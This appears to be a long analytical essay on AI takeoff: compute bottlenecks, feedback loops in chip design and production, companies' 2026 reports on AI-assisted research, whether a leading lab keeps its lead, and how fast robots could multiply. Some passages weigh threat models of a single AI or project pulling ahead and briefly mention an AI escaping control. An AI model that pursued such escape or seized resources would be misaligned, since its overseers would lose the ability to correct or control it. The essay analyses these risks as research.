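AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, and an automated laboratory could multiply its researchers much faster than its chips. Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

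A standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs shows how such a limit works:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is about 0.83, which makes ρ equal to −0.2, and compute stays at 1, then as labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 32 times its starting value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the formula to get a ceiling of about 30 times the current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. It also quotes an argument from Epoch that inputs may limit one another in this way in AI research because they often do elsewhere in the economy, though Epoch added that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

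A 30-fold speed-up would fit a decade of software progress into four months while it lasted. A ceiling that high doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, though it does rule out one that accelerates without limit. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, and if σ were 0.5, it would be only twice the current pace.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at whether these companies used much more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages, which would suggest that the companies could easily replace employees with compute.

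The first calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible. The second gives −0.10, a value the model doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking without more experiments would produce no progress.

The two results differ because the first counts raw computing power, while the second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model. Raw computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, so it looks like a good substitute for staff. But the biggest models grew so quickly that the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

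Neither result is strong, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much compute each company used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if it did. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

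Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that if a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Under Whitfill and Wu's second approach, this wouldn't help, because the same improvement would make the largest models more powerful too, and the laboratory could run no more experiments near that new frontier than it could near the old one.

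The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which supports Eth and Davidson's view. AI systems doing research might become better than people at such predictions, and could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite evidence that many past improvements worked much better in large models than in small ones. If that continues, small experiments will miss some of the best ideas, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips may lack the computing power to use others.

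The answer could also change during a takeoff. In an online discussion of the research, Whitfill suggested that σ might start above 1 and later fall below it, so that progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle. This seems quite plausible, because a laboratory suddenly supplied with millions of researchers would first remove waste that human staff had never had time to deal with, freeing some of its chips for more useful work. Further ways to save computing power would then be harder to find.

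### Chip design and chip production

AI could also increase the supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops and estimate the chance that each would accelerate by itself if people didn't obstruct it through regulation or conflict.

| Loop | What AI would automate | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Work on algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
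| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

One estimate is that the first two loops together have about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three a 90% chance. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Chip technology also has a good record. Each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, although some of that gain came from physical equipment rather than from thinking.

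An AI company could run the software loop almost entirely on its own computers, but it would need outside help to run the other two. Much of the knowledge used in chip manufacturing passes from experienced engineers to their juniors and isn't in any data that an AI company owns. New manufacturing processes also need physical tests. The third loop would require advanced robots as well, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI. If acceleration depended on those two loops, a single project would find it harder to take off alone.

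Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can accelerate together. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, this happens when their strengths add up to more than 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and two others had 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, just above the threshold.

In one of these other loops, a company with better AI earns more or attracts more investment, and buys more chips. This already happens, and it doesn't require AI to design or build anything. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 1.5-fold during the 4.4 months of the example with r = 1.5, and about 200-fold during the 53.5 months of the example with r = 0.7. New chips would therefore make little difference to an explosion, but they could turn a fizzle into an acceleration that is slower than an explosion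 and more widely shared.

That growth could slow for lack of money, electricity or public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet".

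Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from this and other company publications:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of its model Claude Mythos Preview with those of human researchers. The model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.
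- Staff surveyed by Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

All four are self-reported, and none directly measures how much faster AI improves. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and OpenAI's figure shows only how much its staff use AI. People's own estimates of how much AI tools raise their productivity are also unreliable. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But an earlier experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

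AI has had mixed results on research tasks. According to AI companies' reports on their models, AI generally outperforms people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fails at complex debugging. In one academic study, experts rated research ideas from AI highly compared with ideas from people. Another study had AI attempt whole research projects and found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. AI seems most useful where the goal is clear and results can be scored automatically.

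### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test. They ask when AI progress would go on accelerating without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their simplified model, this happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms

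The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to the special case in which AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. The more general condition also applies while people still do much of the research.

They set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. On this scale, the third number is about 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

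To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make engineers roughly ten times as productive.

On these figures, AI was speeding up research, but each improvement was too weak to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and different assumptions can easily change the result. If AI only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain was about 4% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model.

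Other assumptions favour acceleration. One estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when every stage of development is included. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. The gain per point may also have risen. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight would have multiplied their productivity by 3.3, or about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been growing.

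Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, say in a note published by METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" and don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. Wu also helped write the paper, so the paper isn't an entirely independent check on Whitfill and Wu's earlier work.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, is more sceptical. It accepts that AI will become central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because more of the AI agents' work will be lost or repeated as a company adds agents and computing power to a problem. This is a plausible reason for the returns to fall, but the argument depends on how large the losses are, and the companies haven't published enough to show that.

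Forecasts vary just as widely. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could be able to build its successor and still run into diminishing returns.

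### What measurements would settle the question

The pace of AI progress alone isn't enough to tell whether AI research is speeding itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, an improvement in one generation of AI leads to larger effects in later generations. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because human researchers are very good or a company has bought more chips.

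The most useful experiment would keep computing power fixed and change the amount of research labour. A company could randomly assign some teams twice as much AI labour, others twice as much compute for experiments, and others both, then compare how much each team improved its algorithms. If extra labour alone helped a lot, compute would be a weaker bottleneck than sceptics think. Cunningham and colleagues point out that using AI labour would be cheaper than reassigning human researchers, and that a company could start by asking its research managers to predict the results.

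Such an experiment would have to include large models, since results from small ones wouldn't show whether new methods still work at the frontier. The company would also have to repeat it with each new generation of AI. If every additional point on the capability index kept making research at least 15% more productive, and the return to research stayed near 1, the feedback would sustain itself.

To measure how quickly algorithms are improving, outsiders also need to know how much computing power companies used to train their models after 2024. They can't tell how much extra effort this improvement takes without knowing how the companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI. The companies could publish both without revealing how their models work.

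## Whether a leader can keep its lead

Faster research gives a project power over its rivals only if they can't soon match what it can do. In recent years they usually could. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

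In some of these changes a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaïa, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4. Both counts partly reflect how often companies release models, so the size of the gaps is more informative. These were the best scores of six developers in June 2026:

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Equivalent in time |
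|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | About a week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |

The last column uses a finding by Epoch AI that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro's range is 158.4 to 170.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 152.5 to 163.0, so Google may have been closer than it looks.

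GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the trained network and run it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. They put the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points, or four months, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps. Just after a jump, the gap in points is large even though the leading model is only weeks old. GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released seven months earlier. Four to seven months seems a fair range for the lag.

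The real lag could be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, and there is some evidence of this for open-weight models. The index also leaves out models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so nobody could evaluate it independently, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes. The hidden lead was probably modest in this case, because the public could use Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with more safeguards. A company that released nothing could be much further ahead without outsiders knowing.

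### How rivals catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader has published. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors built their own models on it. Developers of open-weight models also release the models themselves. Anyone with enough chips can start from GLM-5.2 and try to improve it, so a newcomer begins months behind the frontier instead of years. That would change if the companies that release the best open models, most of them Chinese, stopped doing so.

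A rival can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The rival needs only an account and a large number of questions, not access to the leader's code or staff. Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers, and less well for the leader's knowledge of how to train the next model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters for requests that look like distillation, as well as for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a request triggers a filter, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said that the filters affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but the testing company Artificial Analysis got the older model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Stricter filters would stop more copying but would also annoy more paying customers.

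People who change jobs take knowledge with them that never appears in a paper or a model's answers, such as which expensive experiments failed. This can save a competitor months. Contracts and high pay reduce these leaks. Telling each employee only part of the method also reduces them, but it slows research.

Theft can transfer more than any of these. A rival that steals the file containing a trained model gets everything the model can do, at least if the rival has the chips to run it. The rival doesn't get the leader's next model, so to keep up it has to steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

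A rival may also discover the same things independently, which secrecy can't prevent and which often takes fewer resources than being first. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek may also have learned from published work or from other models' answers, so the saving may not come entirely from independent discovery. The comparison still suggests that a follower can match a leader's earlier model with less computation than the leader used.

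### What could stop them

A leader could close several of these channels by keeping its best models for its own use. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, and a model that runs on a few well-guarded computers is harder to steal. Developers already do part of this. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 at launch and planned to widen it later through a programme for trusted users. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* describes the same arrangement for the next release, with a public model and a less restricted version of it for vetted organizations.

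A restricted model can be very useful to the few who have it. Before the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners used it to find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos monthly record. An attacker with sole access to such a model could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them.

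In a takeoff, the most important use of a model would be AI research. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article, cites a METR report that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace of progress, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, a company can gain from a model before selling access to it. But a company that sold no access would lose revenue, and its employees could still leave.

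Export controls limit the chips that a follower needs to use what it learns. They make distillation, stolen models and independent research less productive, but don't completely block any of them. DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 despite American controls, because DeepSeek had found more efficient methods. Governments may also restrict access to the models themselves. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links a temporary suspension of Fable 5 to American export controls.

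A country that matches the leader's models may still lack the data centres to run them at the same scale. The economist Tobias Sytsma argues in the article *Decisive Economic Advantage* that DeepSeek's efficiency narrowed the gap in capability, but not necessarily the gaps in use or infrastructure.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), the longer RAND report that the article summarizes, models how these gaps affect one another. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening an initial lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. The definition doesn't require the leader to intend to dominate anyone or to be able to win a war.

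The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, D, measures how much more AI labour the leader uses in its economy. The hardware gap, H, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI. All are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two economies are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

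If T′, D′ and H′ are the yearly changes in the gaps and Y is the gap in income, the equations are:

T′ = s₁T + b × (the smaller of D and H)

D′ = s₂D + cT − e × (D − H, if D is larger than H)

H′ = s₃H + mY

The self-terms s₁, s₂ and s₃ determine how each gap would change if the others didn't exist. A negative self-term means the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive s₁ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the technology gap widens by itself.

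The other terms connect the gaps to each other. The leader learns from using AI on a large scale (b), and better AI encourages wider use (c). Higher income pays for more hardware (m). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds deployment back (e). Sytsma also gives the leader a head start for the first few months by adding a constant to each equation, then lets it fade.

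When hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment determine whether the lead lasts. Both gaps close if two conditions are true:

s₁ + s₂ < 0 and s₁ × s₂ > b × c

The first condition is that the gaps shrink on balance when left alone. The second is that they shrink faster than each can rebuild the other. Suppose the leader starts 0.1 ahead in both technology and deployment, and investment responds quickly to productivity, so Y = T + D. The leader's income is then 22% higher than the follower's.

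| s₁ and s₂ | b and c | s₁ × s₂ against b × c | Leader's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.04 against 0.01 | 3% higher after 20 years |
| −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 against 0.04 | Stays 22% higher |
| −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.04 against 0.81 | 100 times the follower's after four and a half years |
| +0.1 and −0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | −0.02 against 0.01 | 8 times the follower's after 20 years |

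In the third case, the follower could close either the technology gap or the deployment gap if the other didn't exist. The lead grows because heavy use of AI yields data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI spreads further through the economy. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI that does AI research.

In the last case, even a slightly positive s₁ makes the lead grow, although the two self-terms add up to less than zero. The other self-term is negative, so their product is negative and cannot exceed b × c, as it would have to for the lead to shrink.

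A hardware shortage limits how much AI the leader can use, but doesn't necessarily stop its lead from growing. With fast investment, the second condition becomes s₁ × (s₃ + m) > b × m. If both self-terms are −0.2, b is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the condition fails and the lead still grows. The logarithmic gap doubles about every four and a half years, compared with every year in the third case above. The richer economy can afford more chips and power stations, so a shortage that affects both sides may hurt the follower more.

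### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years.

The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in these shares of the runs:

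| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps tended to close in 20% to 24% of the runs, whatever the head start or speed of investment. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold by year 20. Many of these leads were small, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common.

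Self-improving AI caused most of the extreme outcomes. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive s₁. In another 80, the leader pulled away by investing its income in hardware, and in two it did so through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produced such a gap by itself because growing use of AI was soon limited by a hardware shortage. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years in runs with a positive s₁ and about 14.5 years in the others. Some runs with a positive s₁ took only three years.

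Sytsma then tested what the follower could do about it. In each run that had reached a hundredfold gap, the follower now intervened when the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its construction of data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. These are the shares of runs in which the policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20:

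| Policy | Strength | Self-improving AI (positive s₁) | No self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-improving AI, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years. It worked better when the follower acted earlier, preventing about a quarter of these outcomes at the earliest points Sytsma tried. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion is weaker when AI doesn't improve itself, because strong denial then worked almost as well after a moderate delay. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

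These policies may be hard for a follower to carry out. They resemble the controls that the United States, which is ahead, uses against China. In the simulations, though, the follower has a fifth of the leader's income and has to cut off the leader's supplies. It could do this only if it or its allies controlled something the leader couldn't quickly replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

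### Why the shares are not probabilities

The results depend mainly on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't show a 50% chance that one side becomes a hundred times richer. Every value of s₁ from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely, so about 62.5% of the runs had a positive s₁. As the fourth worked case shows, the gaps in such a run can't tend to close. If the upper limit had been 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the runs would have had a positive s₁.

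The upper limit comes from Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automation could speed up software research. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy its advances, which gives about 0.5. Halving either guess would halve the limit. The calculation gives a steady rate at which a gap opens when only the leader has automated its research, but the model uses it as the rate at which an existing gap compounds. For large gaps, this implies much more acceleration than the estimate supports.

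Other ranges have some basis in history. Sytsma bases the speed at which deployment gaps close on the spread of smartphones, and the speed at which hardware gaps close on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But b and c range from 0 to 1 only because there is no evidence about them.

The head starts are also large. With mid-range values, two years of head start and fast investment make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback begins. With values at the top of the range, the leader is about 55 times as rich. The leader starts these runs with a large part of its final advantage, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a lag of a few months.

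Whether a run reached a hundredfold gap depended heavily on the sign of s₁. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative s₁, and only 82 of these, about 5%, reached that gap. Nearly 80% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive s₁ did. So even with generous assumptions about everything else, extreme dominance was rare unless AI progress sped up further AI progress by more than the follower could make up by copying. This fits Hanson's view of ordinary technology, and it makes the single-winner view depend even more on the uncertain returns to AI research.

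Sytsma also keeps every term constant during a run. In reality, a follower that falls further behind has more to copy and might catch up faster. The report notes that the gap could then become very large but stop short of growing forever. Alliances could have a similar effect. The model has no third countries, but several followers could pool their research and chips. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if the winner of a race doesn't gain a decisive strategic advantage, the other nations could at least jointly avoid domination and might catch up in time.

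The model's most serious limitation for the scenario of a single AI taking over is that it compares two economies, either of which could contain many AI systems. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart on Epoch's index, while the best Chinese model was about 8 points behind. The United States could therefore pull far ahead of China while two or more rival American companies remained about equal. Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, so the model can't represent an AI escaping control or using an economy's wealth for its own ends.

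### Why a short lag can matter

A lag of a few months is harmless in most industries, because products don't change much in that time, but it would matter more in AI if research sped up. Suppose a company automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast, while a rival is three months behind. When the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. At the recent rate, that would be 35 points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the gap between the GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

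The rival is still three months behind in calendar time, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, and the gap in progress stops growing if the rival now also progresses ten times as fast. The effect is smaller at twice the normal pace, roughly what METR reports for Anthropic. A four-month lag then equals eight months of ordinary progress.

The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing extra from the leader during those three months. If the rival stole the automated research system after one month, the gap would be about 10 months of progress instead of 30. A leader that expected its progress to speed up would therefore have good reason to stop selling access just before that happened.

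Such a lead might also be temporary. If the tenfold pace lasted a year and progress then stopped because software had reached its limits, the rival would catch up three months later. The full gap would have lasted nine months. To stay ahead after that, the leader would have to use those months to gain something the rival can't copy, such as control of most of the world's chips, factories or weapons.

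## How fast an AI could build a robot workforce

The robot doubling time mainly determines whether a company could turn a software lead of a few months into robots and factories before its rivals caught up.

### Why robots come after software

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that physical growth will start later than software growth and be slower at first. They expect AI to automate AI research before physical work, because research covers a narrower range of tasks, happens entirely on computers and leaves plenty of records to learn from. Data on physical work is expensive to collect. They also guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

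A developer can copy a trained AI at once, but a company with a perfect robot design still has to build every robot. To make millions of them, it needs new factories, which usually take one to two years each to build.

Controlling the robots may be easier than building them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Binder doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees can farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook. But a software takeoff requires only AI that can do AI research, not every remote job, so it might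 begin well before AI could run a factory.

### The robots that exist today

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). They installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the total grew by 9%. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, so it doesn't expect an industrial explosion by then.

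Most industrial robots do narrow jobs. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots handle materials or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder. An industrial arm can be stronger and more precise than a human arm, but engineers have traditionally had to program each of its movements in advance.

Humanoid robots could in principle use equipment designed for people, but they are still rare. A Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, cites a federation count of about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Some of these only collect AI training data, and carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten each. Bank of America forecasts about 90,000 deliveries in 2026, about thirteen times as many, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of robot. Elon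 Musk has said that nearly all the parts in Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and have no supply chain yet.

Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, according to Binder. They learn these skills from recordings of people operating machines remotely. Language models can also run robot arms and fly drones. But Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that humanoid robots are still under pressure to prove they are efficient in real workplaces. Repairing a power station or building a chip factory is much harder than folding laundry, and no group of robots can yet do all the work of making more robots.

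### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages: people working under AI direction, factories that robots run by themselves, and very small machines.

People could start working under AI direction without any new robots. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time. The AI could also use what it learned to reorganize whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better organization would triple output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers by taking manual jobs. Together, these three changes would increase output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold.

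This estimate is probably too high. The threefold gain comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* uses American data in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could remove only about a third of the differences between plants. The two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest very different gains. Ten times the output would also require much more steel and electricity, which better instructions to workers can't provide.

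### Two estimates of the first doubling

Once robots can do all physical work, they can make more robots. They could divide the work among factories, with one making motors, another chips and a third machine tools, as long as the factories could together reproduce the whole set. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that the first doubling at this stage would take about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

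One way to estimate this is to compare the value of a factory's buildings and machines with the value it adds each year:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could, in principle, pay for a second one in a year. By the same calculation, American manufacturing would take about two years to pay for a duplicate of its capital. Davidson and Hadshar, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital for 2022. Both figures should be in trillions, but the ratio between them is the same. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which uses BEA data, puts the value added at $2.68 trillion. A capital stock of $5.4 trillion is plausible, since Binder puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at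 about $27 trillion.

If new factories started producing as soon as someone had paid for them, compounding would shorten the two years to about 1.4. Davidson and Hadshar note that the time could be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But robots would cost less than human workers and could work day and night, and better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive. They conclude that the first doubling would take roughly a year or less.

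However, manufacturing includes food and medicine production, which can't be switched to making robots. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on, and these would have to grow too.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

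But $100,000 covers only a share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If companies normally spread that cost over ten years, doubling the robot population every year would mean recovering it in one year, at ten times the annual cost. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two, and might not be possible. Davidson and Hadshar say these problems matter less at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

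Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and the paper treats this method as less reliable than the other. The main text says the doubling time might be "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". As a precedent, the paper notes that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

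Binder's method includes the mines and power stations. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how quickly industry could mobilize for war. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Other tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns.

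The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose an economy makes a single good that serves as both material and machinery. For every 100 units it makes in a year, it uses up 40 as materials and 10 to replace worn-out machines, leaving 50 for growth. If making 100 units a year takes a stock of 70 units of machinery, the stock can grow at a rate of 50/70, or about 0.71 a year, which doubles it in just under a year.

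With many industries, the same reasoning becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix. A contains the goods and services each industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and K the buildings and machines each industry needs. The solution is the mix that lets all industries grow at the same rate, g, the highest rate they can sustain. This mix contains much more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

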